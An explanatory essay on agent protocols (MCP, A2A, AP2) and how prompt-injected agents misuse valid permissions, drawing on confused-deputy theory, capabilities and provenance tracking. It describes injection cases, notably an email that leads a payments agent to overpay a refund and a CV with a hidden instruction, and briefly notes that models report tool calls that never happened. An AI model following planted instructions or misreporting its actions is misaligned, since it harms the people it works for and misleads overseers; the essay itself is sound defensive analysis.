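# Secure agent protocols and the misuse of valid permissions by the language models that use them

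## Agents, secure channels and access tokens

Secure agent protocols are rules for how programs built on language models connect to tools and to one another. They encrypt messages in transit, verify each party's identity and limit what each party may request. Even when these protections work as specified, a model can misuse valid permissions by taking a harmful action that passes every protocol and permission check. This differs from a protocol flaw, where the rules themselves contain a weakness, and from credential theft, where someone acts under a stolen identity.

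### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that software, called the host, runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and send messages. On each turn, the host combines the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the results of earlier steps into a single stream of text. The model reads the stream and produces more text, which may include a tool call. This is a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments (for example, a search tool and the words to search for). The model cannot carry out the call itself, so the host finds it in the output, decides whether to allow it and, if so, passes it to the tool and adds the result to the stream. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a call.

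Messages from other agents reach the model as passages in the same sequence as emails, web pages, database rows and the user's own words. Hosts label where each passage came from, and developers train models to give a user's request more weight than a stranger's web page. But the labels are more text for the model to interpret, and nothing in the loop forces it to treat a passage as information rather than an order. An agent therefore has no boundary as firm as the one a conventional program normally keeps between its code and the data it processes.

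Prompt injection takes advantage of this. A prompt injection is text that a model reads and follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the person it works for. The text does not need a security hole to reach the model, since reading such material is usually part of the model's job. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for messages between agents that carry evidence for their claims, counts any agent that reads web pages, emails or tool results as open to steering by an adversary. A planted instruction that the model reads and ignores is only an attempted injection, so whether a passage is an injection depends partly on the model.

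### MCP and A2A

Without a common standard, every pairing of an AI application with a tool needs its own connector. According to *A2ABREAK*, a security analysis of one of the agent protocols (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a shared interface reduces the number of connectors for N applications and M tools from N × M to N + M. For ten applications and fifty tools, that is 60 connectors instead of 500.

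The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the common standard by which agents discover and call tools. It also covers read-only data sources and reusable prompt templates. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates a separate client for each server it uses. A server is a program that offers tools or data, either on the user's own machine or across the internet. When the model proposes an action, the host passes it to the right client, which sends a request to its server. The response returns to the model through the client and then the host. The full conversation stays with the host, while servers receive only the context they need and cannot look into one another. The host is also responsible for enforcing security policies and obtaining the user's consent.

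Even though the servers are separate, a result from one can shape the model's next call to another, because the results from both enter the same stream of text. The current version of MCP passes even more through the model because it handles each request without a session. Model Context Protocol (2026), the release post, advises a server that must keep track of something between calls to give the model an explicit reference, which the model passes back as an argument in the next call.

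The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, standardizes how agents find and authenticate one another and delegate tasks, much as MCP standardizes how they connect to tools. Each agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of its skills, its address and the ways a caller may authenticate. Lotfi and colleagues divide an A2A exchange into six stages.

1. Discovery: the calling agent fetches the other agent's card.
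2. Authentication: the caller proves its identity by one of the methods on the card.
3. Initiation: the caller sends a message, and the remote agent either answers at once or opens a task.
4. Execution: the remote agent works on the task and reports progress.
5. Interruption, where needed: the remote agent pauses to ask for more input or for fresh authentication, then resumes.
6. Termination: the task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected.

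A peer agent is another agent that has authenticated itself and may send messages or tasks. By design, A2A doesn't require peers to reveal their reasoning, memory or tools to each other. This suits companies that want to cooperate without exposing how their systems work, but it also prevents an agent that hands over a task from observing how the peer carries it out. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added optional signatures for agent cards, which let a caller verify cryptographically whose card it has fetched.

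Both standards are now part of the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI set up in December 2025. Anthropic donated MCP at the founding, and according to Model Context Protocol (2025) the project's existing maintainers keep control of its technical direction. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and it joined the new foundation on August 17, 2026, as announced in the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation had fewer than 40 members at its launch and now has more than 250.

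Both protocols are in practical use. MCP's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation lists A2A deployments in finance, supply chains and phones, including Huawei's use of it to connect a phone's built-in assistant with agents inside individual apps.

### What a secure channel provides

A2A runs over HTTPS, as do remote MCP servers in practice. HTTPS is ordinary web traffic inside a channel protected by Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the browser padlock. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's technical standards, published the current specification in July 2026 as a minor update to TLS 1.3. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* lists three properties the channel should have.

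- Confidentiality: only the two endpoints, the parties at either end, can read the data. An observer can still see roughly how much they send, because TLS does not hide the length of messages.
- Integrity: nobody can alter the data on the way without the endpoints detecting it.
- Authentication: each connection proves the server's identity to the client. Proof of the client's identity is optional.

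TLS sets up a secure channel in two steps. The first is a handshake, in which each side typically sends the other a newly generated public value. Both sides can use these values to compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot. The server also sends a certificate, which ties its name to a public key, and signs the record of the handshake with the matching private key. Each side then sends a check value calculated over everything exchanged so far, so that they can detect tampering with the negotiation. In the second step, the two sides encrypt and protect each piece of traffic with keys derived from the shared secret.

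Client authentication, which is optional in TLS, matters more between agents than when a person browses an online shop. A payments service must identify the agent calling it. It can require the agent to present a certificate as the server does, which is called mutual TLS, or rely on a credential that the agent sends inside the secure channel.

These properties are meant to hold even against an attacker with, in Rescorla's words, "complete control of the network". The Dolev–Yao model, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao set out in the early 1980s, is the standard way to define such an attacker precisely. The attacker can read, drop, delay, reorder, replay or alter any message, and can send its own. In the usual form of the model, it can also take part as an ordinary user with its own keys. It cannot break the cryptography, which means it cannot decrypt a message or forge a signature without the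 right key, or guess a random secret.

Suppose an attacker of this kind captures an encrypted request for a $40 refund. The attacker cannot decrypt it and change the amount to $120, but can block the request, or hold it back and send it again later. A sound protocol has to handle both.

The Dolev–Yao attacker has great power over network traffic but, by default, no control over the honest parties at either end. Internet standards make much the same assumption. The IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* notes that the 2003 threat model assumed the machines taking part in an exchange were not compromised, and described protection as "extraordinarily difficult" if one was.

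### How an access token works

Once a web service has identified a caller, it must still determine what the caller may do. Many services use OAuth for this, a standard for granting one program limited access to another on somebody's behalf. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) begins by describing the practice OAuth replaced, in which an application that wanted a user's data took the user's password. The application then had far more access than it needed, with no time limit, and the user could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also shut out every other application that used it.

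OAuth instead gives the application its own credential. Hardt distinguishes four roles. The resource owner, often a person, can grant access. The client is the application that requests access. The resource server holds the data or provides the service, and the authorization server issues the credentials. One organization may run both servers. The sequence below includes MCP's additions and assumes the common case, in which a person is present to consent.

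1. The client sends the person's browser to the authorization server, with the permissions it wants and the address of the service it means to call.
2. The person logs in there and consents. The client never handles the password.
3. The browser returns to the client with a short code, and the client exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that stands for the permission granted.
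4. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the service.
5. The service checks the token and, if it is valid for that request, does what the client asked.

In the last step, the service checks that the token is genuine and has not expired. It also checks that the token's scope, the set of operations it permits, includes the one requested. A scope is typically a short label such as "files:read". Finally, the service checks that it is the token's audience, the service entitled to accept it.

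Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and requires a server to refuse any token that was not issued for it. A token for a calendar service therefore can't be used at a payments service, even if the calendar service is malicious and tries to pass it on. Servers reject expired tokens with a standard error. If a token's scope is too narrow, the server returns a different error that specifies the scope needed, and the client can then request a wider grant. The latest revision also tightened how clients verify a token's issuer.

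Not every tool call uses such a token. Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers running on the user's machine are supposed to take their credentials from the local environment. OAuth also lets a client obtain a token on its own behalf, without a person's approval, which suits a company's agent working through a queue of customers.

In a typical host, the model never handles the access token. The model proposes a call, and the host attaches the token to it. The token shows the service that the request came from a client holding a valid permission, but it does not record how the model arrived at the request.

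### A refund in which every check passes

An example adapted from Ghosh combines these parts. An online shop runs agent A for customer service and agent B for payments. A person at the shop has approved one refund of up to $200 on order 81, and the approval is valid for one hour. A asks B to refund $120 on that order. The request and the $200 limit come from Ghosh. The adaptation restricts the approval to a single refund and adds that the shop owes this customer $40 and that the $120 figure comes from the customer's email.

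The customer emails to complain about the order. A's job is to answer email, so its host correctly puts the email into the model's stream of text. The model follows a passage in the email as an instruction and proposes a message asking B to refund $120 on order 81. A's host sends the message, and B's side runs four checks before it pays.

- The channel. A and B are connected over TLS. Nobody on the network has read or altered the request, and the amount that arrives is the amount A sent. This check passes.
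- The identity. A has authenticated itself by the method on B's agent card, with a key that no one has stolen. The message really is from A, so this check passes too.
- The token. A's access token is genuine and has not expired. Its audience is B, and its scope covers refund requests. It passes.
- The limit. The approval is for order 81, and the request is for order 81. The amount, $120, is below $200, the hour has not run out, and B has made no earlier refund under this approval. It passes.

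B pays $120. The shop owed $40, so it has lost $80.

B would have refused if the email had led A to ask for $250, for a refund on order 82 or for a second refund on order 81, or to make its request after the hour was up. The $200 limit caps the shop's loss from overpayment at $160, since the correct refund was $40. But none of the four checks compares the request with the correct amount, so any amount from $0 to $200 passes.

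The approval is arguably at fault, since the fourth check would have stopped the overpayment if a person had approved exactly $40. B could also look up what the shop owes before paying, provided the figure is in a record that A did not write. Either remedy depends on someone or something other than A having worked out the right amount, which is a large part of what the shop deployed A to do. Ghosh accepts the same limit for the protocol proposed in *PCM*, writing that "the grant, not the agent, sets the limit", so a prompt-injected agent can still request anything its grants allow.

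## What a channel guarantee says and what it leaves open

B's first two checks in the refund example, on the channel and on A's identity, depend on protocols whose designers can prove mathematically that they work. Programs such as Tamarin and ProVerif take a model of the protocol and a precisely stated property, and try either to prove that the property holds against a Dolev–Yao attacker or to find a run that violates it. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand, 2026) reviewed 53 studies that used these programs and found that researchers verified authentication more often than any other group of properties.

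### The authentication property

When one agent asks another for a refund, the property is that whenever B accepts a message m as coming from A, A earlier sent m to B. In symbols, with i and j standing for moments in a run:

∀ A, B, m, j: Accept(B, A, m, j) ⇒ ∃ i < j: Send(A, B, m, i)

Tamarin's *Property Specification*, a chapter of the program's manual, gives almost the same formula but leaves out the recipient.

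- "Whenever" means in every run. Tamarin represents a run as a trace, a timed list of labeled events, and the property must hold in every trace the model allows, including those in which the attacker interferes. A single counterexample refutes it.
- "B accepts m as coming from A" is an event in B's program, the point at which B has finished its checks and believes that A is the sender.
- "A earlier sent m" is an event in A's program. The content must match exactly and the sending must come first. The formula contains no condition on why A sent m.
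- "To B" rules out a genuine message that A addressed to some other service and an attacker redirected.

The property usually has an exception for stolen keys, since B cannot tell A from someone else who has A's key. The manual therefore states its guarantees only for honest agents, which it defines as agents whose keys are not compromised. Agent A is still honest by this definition when it follows the planted instruction in the customer's email.

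Authentication comes in several strengths, which Gavin Lowe ranked in 1997. At the lowest level, aliveness, B learns only that A has taken part in the protocol at some point. Weak agreement adds that A was taking part with B, though the two may hold different data. Under non-injective agreement they also agree on the content, which is roughly the property above. Injective agreement also requires that A sent a separate message for each one B accepts, so an attacker cannot replay an old request. Each message then has to contain something fresh, such as a new random number.

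The table applies the top two levels to four runs in which the shop owes the customer $40. B is assumed to pay every request it accepts, to isolate the effect of authentication.

| Run | A sends | B accepts | Non-injective agreement | Injective agreement | Shop's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | $40 | $40 | holds | holds | $0 |
| Request altered on the network | $40 | $120 | fails | fails | $80 |
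| Request replayed | $40, once | $40, twice | holds | fails | $40 |
| Injected request | $120 | $120 | holds | holds | $80 |

A protocol with injective agreement prevents the altered and replayed runs. The injected run still satisfies injective agreement, because A sent one request for $120 and B later accepted it once. The shop loses as much as it would to an attacker who could rewrite its traffic.

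### Why the guarantee holds in harmful runs

The refund is one case of a general argument.

1. The guarantee covers every run of the protocol, whatever the parties use it for.
2. The guarantee treats the content of a message as opaque, so the meaning of the message has no effect on whether the guarantee holds.
3. An agent chooses the content of its messages by interpreting text that others wrote.

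The guarantee therefore holds in harmful runs as well as harmless ones, and someone with no key or network access can cause a harmful one.

Premise 1 describes a property designers want. Rescorla presents TLS as independent of the application that uses it, and this independence lets newer protocols such as MCP and A2A run on top of it.

The formula supports premise 2. The variable m appears once in the sending and once in the acceptance, so replacing "refund $40" with "refund $120" in both places leaves the formula true. The TLS specification likewise describes application data as "opaque to TLS". The same holds for systems built for agents. *aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a gateway that authenticates every message a user sends to an agent, using a code computed over the user's identity, the session, a single-use number, the time and a hash of the content. A hash is a short fingerprint that exposes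 any alteration, and the gateway can compute one for any text. *aiAuthZ* states that the gateway does not detect prompt injection. Injected text passes through by design, but it cannot change which user's identity the session carries.

Only premise 3 concerns language models, and the customer's email in the refund example is one case of it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes another, in which a job candidate hides an instruction in a CV and so affects the score a recruiter's model gives the CV.

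The first two premises are enough to show that the guarantee holds in any harmful run. The third explains why such runs occur without a theft or a break in the protocol. Suppose A were a fixed program that copied the amount owed from the shop's ledger. A proof that the program copies correctly, together with the authentication property, would show that every request B accepts from A is for the right amount. When a model chooses the amount instead, the shop has no comparable proof about A, and the authentication property cannot provide one.

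Authentication still prevents a great deal of harm, because it lets B reject any request that an outsider has forged or altered. But it doesn't help B distinguish among the requests that A really sent. If one in a thousand of A's requests results from an injection, so does one in a thousand of the requests that B correctly attributes to A.

### Four kinds of failure

Reports of damage by agents often group misuse of valid permissions with other failures that need different fixes. Asking one question for each kind of failure helps to tell them apart.

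| Kind of failure | Test question | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the specification | Did the protocol fail to provide a property it should have, although everyone followed its rules? | Change the rules |
| Bug in an implementation | Did some party's software break the rules? | Patch the software |
| Stolen or forged credential | Did someone use a credential that the issuer had not given to them? | Revoke the credential |
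| Misuse of valid permissions | Would the harmful action still have passed with sound rules, correct software and every credential in its owner's hands? | Narrow the permission, or check the action itself |

If a payments service accepts a token meant for a calendar service, it has an implementation bug, because MCP requires servers to refuse such tokens. Under a standard that did not cover token audiences, the same event would suggest a flaw in the specification. If the calendar service presented the token, it also used a credential that belonged to its client, so the answer to the question about stolen credentials is yes as well. The answer to the last question is no, because a correct payments service would have refused the token.

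The injected $120 request shows the reverse pattern. The rules worked as written, B's software followed them, and A used its own token at the service the token named. Correcting everything in the first three rows would not change the outcome, so this is misuse of valid permissions. The classification would be the same if A had misread an innocent email and arrived at $120 by mistake, because none of the questions depends on an attacker.

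Some incidents begin as misuse of valid permissions and become credential theft. For example, an injected instruction might lead an agent that can read its own token to send the token to a stranger. If the agent had permission to message the stranger, sending the token is misuse of valid permissions, and the stranger's later use of it is credential theft. Revoking the token stops the stranger from using it, but the agent could leak the replacement in the same way.

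A failure that looks like misuse can also come from the protocol's rules. Lotfi and colleagues point out that A2A does not pass on the original user's identity when one agent forwards a task to another. A user may then receive a request for credentials and have no way within the protocol to tell which agent started it. Even implementations that follow the rules exactly have this problem, so it is a specification flaw.

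Blame is harder to assign when a specification doesn't cover a case. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) examines the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's standard for purchases that agents make on a person's behalf. In one scenario, a payment provider serves competing merchants and keeps all their payment tokens in one store without recording which merchant each token belongs to, so one merchant can obtain a token for a rival's customer. AP2 leaves much of the deployment to implementers, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the specification or the provider is at fault. Either way, this isn't misuse of valid permissions, because no merchant had permission to use a rival's tokens.

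The boundary also depends on how finely an organization writes its permissions. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) describes agents on scientific supercomputers that inherit all of a user's access. A user with access to three projects may start an agent for only one of them. If planted text leads the agent to read files from the other two, authentication and authorization both succeed, so the reading is a misuse of valid permissions. If the computing center limits the agent's profile to its own project, the same reading breaks a rule and the center's software can stop it.

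### The comparison with people and ordinary programs

One objection is that this argument isn't specific to AI. A clerk who reads the customer's email could be fooled into asking for $120, and a billing program with a wrong formula could repeatedly request the wrong refund over a perfect channel. The observation is correct, since premises 1 and 2 apply to any endpoint and premise 3 is true of the clerk as well as the model. The gap is as old as secure channels, and internet threat models exclude it through the assumption that the machines at either end are sound.

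But not all the repairs for an ordinary program work for a language model. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a form and a careless program passes it to a database as a command. Developers can fix that fault with parameterized queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database never interprets it as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent, so David C calls them "inherently confusable". The training and labels that developers use against injection make an attack harder but not impossible. This is a judgment about current models and hasn't been proven, but it means that an operator has to plan for some injections getting through.

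Ghosh gives the reliance on untrusted text as one of three reasons the problem is more serious for language models than for conventional services. Another is that models are known to report results from tool calls that never happened. B therefore has reason to doubt A's account of what it did even when nobody has attacked A, which is one reason to attach signed evidence to such claims. Conventional programs also report false successes, but usually because of a bug that a developer can reproduce and remove.

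The remaining reason is that agents work in chains. If B accepts a false statement from A, it can become a premise for every agent that B then instructs. This seems to me a weaker point of contrast

, since offices full of people and chains of ordinary programs pass errors along too, and Ghosh argues the point without measuring the difference.

An agent is more like the clerk than the program. A clerk can't separate instructions from data by any mechanical rule either, so shops use spending limits, second signatures and audits. These controls also suit agents, because they limit what an employee can do even when the employee is mistaken or deceived.

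### Protocols that carry a purpose

A second objection is that premise 2 is true of today's channels but need not be true of future ones. A protocol could carry the reason for a request along with the sender's identity, and the receiver could refuse requests that don't fit the reason.

How much this helps depends on who states the purpose. If A states in its request that $120 is the amount owed, authentication establishes only that A wrote that statement, as it does for the rest of the request. An agent compromised by prompt injection can sign a false reason as easily as a true one.

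A purpose that a person states in advance is more useful, and payment companies have begun to build protocols based on it. In early 2026, Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, a standard that cryptographically ties an agent's purchases to a person's authorization. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, describes Verifiable Intent and AP2 as contributions to a common foundation for agent payments.

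AP2 shows how such a system works when the shopper isn't present.

1. The shopping agent drafts a mandate, a document that sets out what the shopper wants and the limits on the purchase.
2. A separate program, which contains no language model, displays the draft to the shopper and obtains consent. The signed result is an open mandate, and it names the agent's public key.
3. The shopper leaves. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
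4. The agent signs a closed mandate for that exact checkout with its own key.
5. The merchant and the payment provider each check the signatures, the link between the two mandates, and whether the purchase stays within the shopper's limits.

These checks close part of the gap. If the shopper sets the relevant limits and the verifiers enforce them, a prompt-injected agent can't exceed the shopper's budget or reuse the approval for a different checkout. The signed record also helps in disputes over who should bear a loss. Mastercard promotes Verifiable Intent partly as proof of authorization and a basis for recourse.

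The protocol's guarantees do not rule out bad purchases within the limits. Aviv and colleagues built a test system because AP2 had no complete public deployment, and several of their attacks succeeded without forging anything. They manipulated what the agent read before it signed, so the signatures were valid on a transaction the user had not intended. They add that an analysis in Tamarin or ProVerif will miss this if it models the signed documents but not how the agent produced them. They require verifiers to enforce the limits explicitly, without assuming that the limits express what the user wanted. The agent drafts those limits in step 1, so a manipulated agent can propose bad ones, which the user must then catch by reading the screen carefully.

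Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, distinguish whether an action follows the rules from whether it does what the user wanted, two questions that the word "verified" tends to merge. The first has a definite answer, which a system can confirm afterward, but they argue that the second doesn't, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe the user's state of mind. They object to the name of Verifiable Intent but consider its engineering sound, since it binds the amount, the merchant and the time window and doesn't claim to enforce the open-ended instructions it carries.

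This seems too pessimistic for some tasks. In the refund example, B can compare the amount with the shop's records without knowing anyone's state of mind. When an independent record shows the right answer, someone can write the purpose as a rule. There is no such record for finding a suitable apartment or writing a tactful reply, so a system that checks those purposes has to interpret language.

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a system that checks seven properties each time one agent delegates a task to another. Six are fixed rules, such as the rule that an agent can't pass on more authority than it received. An exhaustive search of 2.7 million states of a model of the system found no violations of these rules. The seventh property is that the delegated task preserves the original intent, which the system checks with keyword rules and a small language model that judges whether one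 text contradicts another. The small model caught 1.7 percent of malicious delegations before specialized training and 88.3 percent after training on 190 examples. When the tests used sophisticated paraphrases, the intent check stopped only 3 of 23. It therefore added little protection against a capable attacker, but the fixed rules still confined the other 20 to permitted operations.

Judgments about purpose are also hard to pass between companies. Suppose A's company estimates that a request probably matches the customer's wishes and sends B's company that estimate as a score. Bhatia and Neuman point out that B's company can trust the score without checking it, try to redo the judgment without the original conversation, or ask for the conversation and receive the customer's private messages. Limits on amount and time don't have this problem, because B can check them against the request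 itself.

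## The confused deputy, defined exactly

In the refund example, a customer who cannot issue refunds gets one by influencing an agent that can. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. MCP's documentation applies the term more narrowly, to a problem with consent and tokens. The name comes from a case decades older than language models, and later theory shows which of these attacks better permissions can prevent.

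### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The system directory SYSX held a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To let it write to STAT, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which covered every file in SYSX.

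The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler tried to open BILL for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the license covered the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler's inability to separate its two sources of authority. The user who ran it lent it permission to write the user's files, and the license let it write in SYSX. The compiler was supposed to use the license for statistics and the user's permission for debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler could not specify which authority to use.

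The obvious repairs all have problems.

- The compiler could refuse to write output to other directories. But users had good reasons to send output there.
- It could refuse any file in SYSX. But its programmers wrote the output code before the name SYSX existed, and some users might have legitimate access to files in that directory.
- It could refuse the name BILL. But SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.
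- It could state with each request which of its two authorities it was using. Tymshare added a system call for this, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the call did not extend easily to permissions for things other than files.

The rules for opening a file grew until they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy points out that the output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the compiler received its license. A shop that adds a payment tool to an existing email agent makes a similar change. The agent handles email as before, but text in an email that could once cause only a bad reply can now cause a payment.

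### Ambient authority and capabilities

Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens by itself, without a key, for anyone entitled to enter. Unix files work this way. A program gives a file's name, and the system checks whether the program's user has permission. An access control list typically records who may use each resource.

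A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and a user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file. The compiler writes statistics through its own capability and debugging output through the user's. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no capability for that file to pass to the compiler. Giving the compiler the file's name doesn't help, because the compiler no longer opens files by name.

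Miller and colleagues argue that access lists invite this confusion because names and permissions reach a program by separate routes. In Hardy's case, the compiler combined a name from the user with permission from the license. A capability system can have a property they call "no designation without authority": nobody can refer to a resource without also having the right to use it. This property also removes ambient authority, because a program selects the authority it will use by referring to the resource.

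Another advantage of capability systems is that they can give each running program its own small set of permissions. Access lists usually identify user accounts, so every program a person starts has all of that person's access, as with the supercomputer agents described earlier.

Agents tend to bring back ambient authority, because a typical host attaches its stored token to whatever call the model proposes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from the operating-system case. First, the program making the decision is probabilistic and depends on its prompt. Second, the chain of authority runs through people, companies and several pieces of software. Third, the adversary's request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit call, whereas Hardy's compiler received the file name in a field meant for file names.

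Miller and colleagues write that when names and authority are inseparable, a malicious party cannot get a deputy to use a resource that the party isn't allowed to access. They call this kind of misuse the common type of the confused deputy problem. They don't promise that capabilities will prevent every confusion. A program with several capabilities might try each one until a request succeeds, so it still has to keep track of what each capability is for.

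### A definition with two clauses

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), tested how far this protection extends. They first needed an exact definition of an attack, and they believe theirs was the first formal one. It applies to programs in a small language. Each program is a sequence of commands, and each command runs with a fixed level of authority. Every memory location has an owner, and a command may write to a location only if the command's authority is at least as high as the owner's. The program has one slot for the adversary's code, which runs with the adversary's authority. The definition concerns a set of locations that the adversary wants to change.

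A program is free from confused-deputy attacks, for a given starting memory, if at least one of two clauses holds for every such location r and for any code the adversary puts in the slot.

1. No adversary control: r would have ended with the same content whatever code the adversary had used.
2. Direct adversary write: the adversary could have put that content in r by running code alone, with no authority but its own.

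Let F(a, r) be the final content of r when the adversary's code is a and the whole program runs. Let D(a, r) be the final content when code a runs alone. The condition is then:

∀ a, r: [∀ a′: F(a′, r) = F(a, r)] or [∃ a″: D(a″, r) = F(a, r)]

The formula covers only runs that finish. If clause 1 holds for a location, the adversary did not affect that location. If clause 2 holds, the adversary did not need a deputy to affect it.

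The definition depends only on outcomes, so it can be applied to a language model without knowing what the model intended or whether it obeyed an instruction. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an indirect prompt injection as an agent following instructions from an unauthorized source and taking an action that does not serve the user's task. Applying that definition requires knowing which text caused the action, and the paper leaves this to an idealized function that may have no perfect implementation. A tester can instead check clause 1 by changing the text and comparing the outcomes, although no finite number of trials can establish that it holds for every possible text.

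The definition covers only writes, because Rajani and colleagues do not analyze read permissions. Leaks of secrets by an agent therefore need a separate analysis.

### Four attacks, one of which capabilities stop

Rajani and colleagues work through four attacks.

In the compiler example, the adversary supplies source code and a reference to an output location, and the compiler writes the compiled program there. With ordinary permission checks, the adversary can point the compiler at a protected location. Clause 1 fails because different source code would leave different content there. Clause 2 fails because the adversary cannot write to that location itself. Under capability rules, the adversary can obtain references only to locations that it may write to itself, so clause 2 holds and there is no attack.

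In the value attack, the adversary writes a value to a location it can access, and a trusted program copies that value into a fixed, protected location. The adversary thus chooses the protected location's final value, such as 41 or 42. It never handles a reference to the protected location, because the program had one from the start. Rajani and colleagues suggest SQL injection through a web server as a practical example.

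An adversary can influence what a trusted program writes through a branch in its code. For example, the program might read a true-or-false value that the adversary can set, then write 41 to a protected location if the value is true and 42 if it is false. Both numbers are in the program's own code, but the adversary decides which one the program writes.

In the attack through initial memory, the program's memory already contains a reference to a protected location when the program starts, so the adversary does not have to put it there. The trusted program reads this reference and uses it to write a value the adversary chose.

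In the compiler case, the deputy gets the reference from the adversary, which Rajani and colleagues call explicit designation. In the other three, the deputy already has the reference, and the adversary influences how the deputy uses it, which they call implicit designation. Capability rules prevent only explicit designation, because they control who may hold a reference, and in the other attacks the deputy is entitled to the reference it holds.

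Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every attack if it is also true that neither the trusted code nor the starting memory contains references to the protected locations the adversary wants to change. An exception for "endorsed" code is explained below. Under these conditions, the trusted code never writes to those locations. They concede that such restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

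### Tracking where values come from

Stopping the remaining attacks requires checking what influenced a write as well as who performs it. As the program runs, provenance tracking labels every value with the lowest level of trust among the data that went into it. Before a write to a protected location, the system checks the labels of both the value and the reference, and halts the program if either label is too low.

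A limited form of tracking follows only data that the program reads and copies. It misses influence through a branch, because the numbers 41 and 42 come from trusted code and have high labels. Full tracking adds a label for the program's current position. When the program enters a branch or loop, the system lowers this label to match the condition that led there, so any write inside counts as influenced by the condition. The system restores the old label when the program leaves.

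| Attack | What the adversary supplies | Ordinary permission checks | Capabilities | Tracking of copied data | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | a reference and a value | succeeds | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Value | a value | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |
| Branch | a choice between two values | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | stopped |
| Initial memory | a value | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |

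Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents confused-deputy attacks "unconditionally", meaning for every program and starting memory in their language. Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, points out that this guarantee applies only within that language. In a real system, influence may travel by a route that the labels don't track.

The proof relies on information-flow integrity, an older requirement that untrusted data must not affect trusted data. Its standard form, noninterference, requires that if two runs start with matching protected contents, their protected contents also match at the end, even if everything else differs at the start, including the adversary's code. A program that meets this requirement is free from confused-deputy attacks, because clause 1 holds for every protected location and clause 2 holds for every location the adversary itself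 can write to.

Noninterference can also fail without an attack, so the reverse is not true. Suppose a program copies an unprotected location into a protected one, in a run where the adversary has no slot. The result depends on what the unprotected location held at the start, so noninterference fails, but there is no attack because no adversary takes part. Much the same happens when an agent copies a wrong figure from an old, unprotected note.

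Full tracking has two main drawbacks. It is much harder to implement than the limited form because the system must maintain labels for every value and every branch. It also stops harmless programs, such as one that uses low-trust data to choose between two numbers and writes the chosen number to a higher-trust location, even when no adversary is involved.

The second drawback is likely to be much greater for a language model. Any passage in the model's input may affect any part of its output, so a cautious system has to give the whole output the label of the least trusted passage. After reading one customer's email, agent A could no longer request any refund, including a correct one. For this reason, some provenance systems for agents limit which steps read untrusted text.

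### What endorsement permits

Some influence on protected data is legitimate. A user of Hardy's compiler should be able to affect the billing file, since compiling a longer program may cost more. But the user cannot write to that file directly, so both clauses of the definition fail and an ordinary bill counts as an attack.

Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer endorse a command to mark that it intentionally acts on another party's input. The definition then applies only to stretches of the program without endorsed commands. In the compiler example, the programmer endorses the command that calculates the bill and writes it to the billing file, but not the one that writes the compiled program. A user can then change the bill by submitting a longer program, but overwriting the billing file with compiled code still counts as an attack.

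Endorsement records a decision to accept influence, but it doesn't show that the decision was sound. If a user can exploit the billing formula to be charged nothing, the definition doesn't count this as a confused deputy attack, because the formula is inside an endorsed command.

More recent work also needs exceptions. *Type-Confusion Security* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange service that collects money by calling a payment function supplied by the customer. An attacker supplies the exchange's own payment function instead, so the exchange pays out when it should be collecting. The paper's remedy is to treat any call through a customer-supplied reference as untrusted and to have the exchange's payment function refuse untrusted calls. The paper includes a proof, checked in Lean, that programs following its rules are free from confused-deputy attacks, as it defines them,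 even if the attacker breaks the rules.

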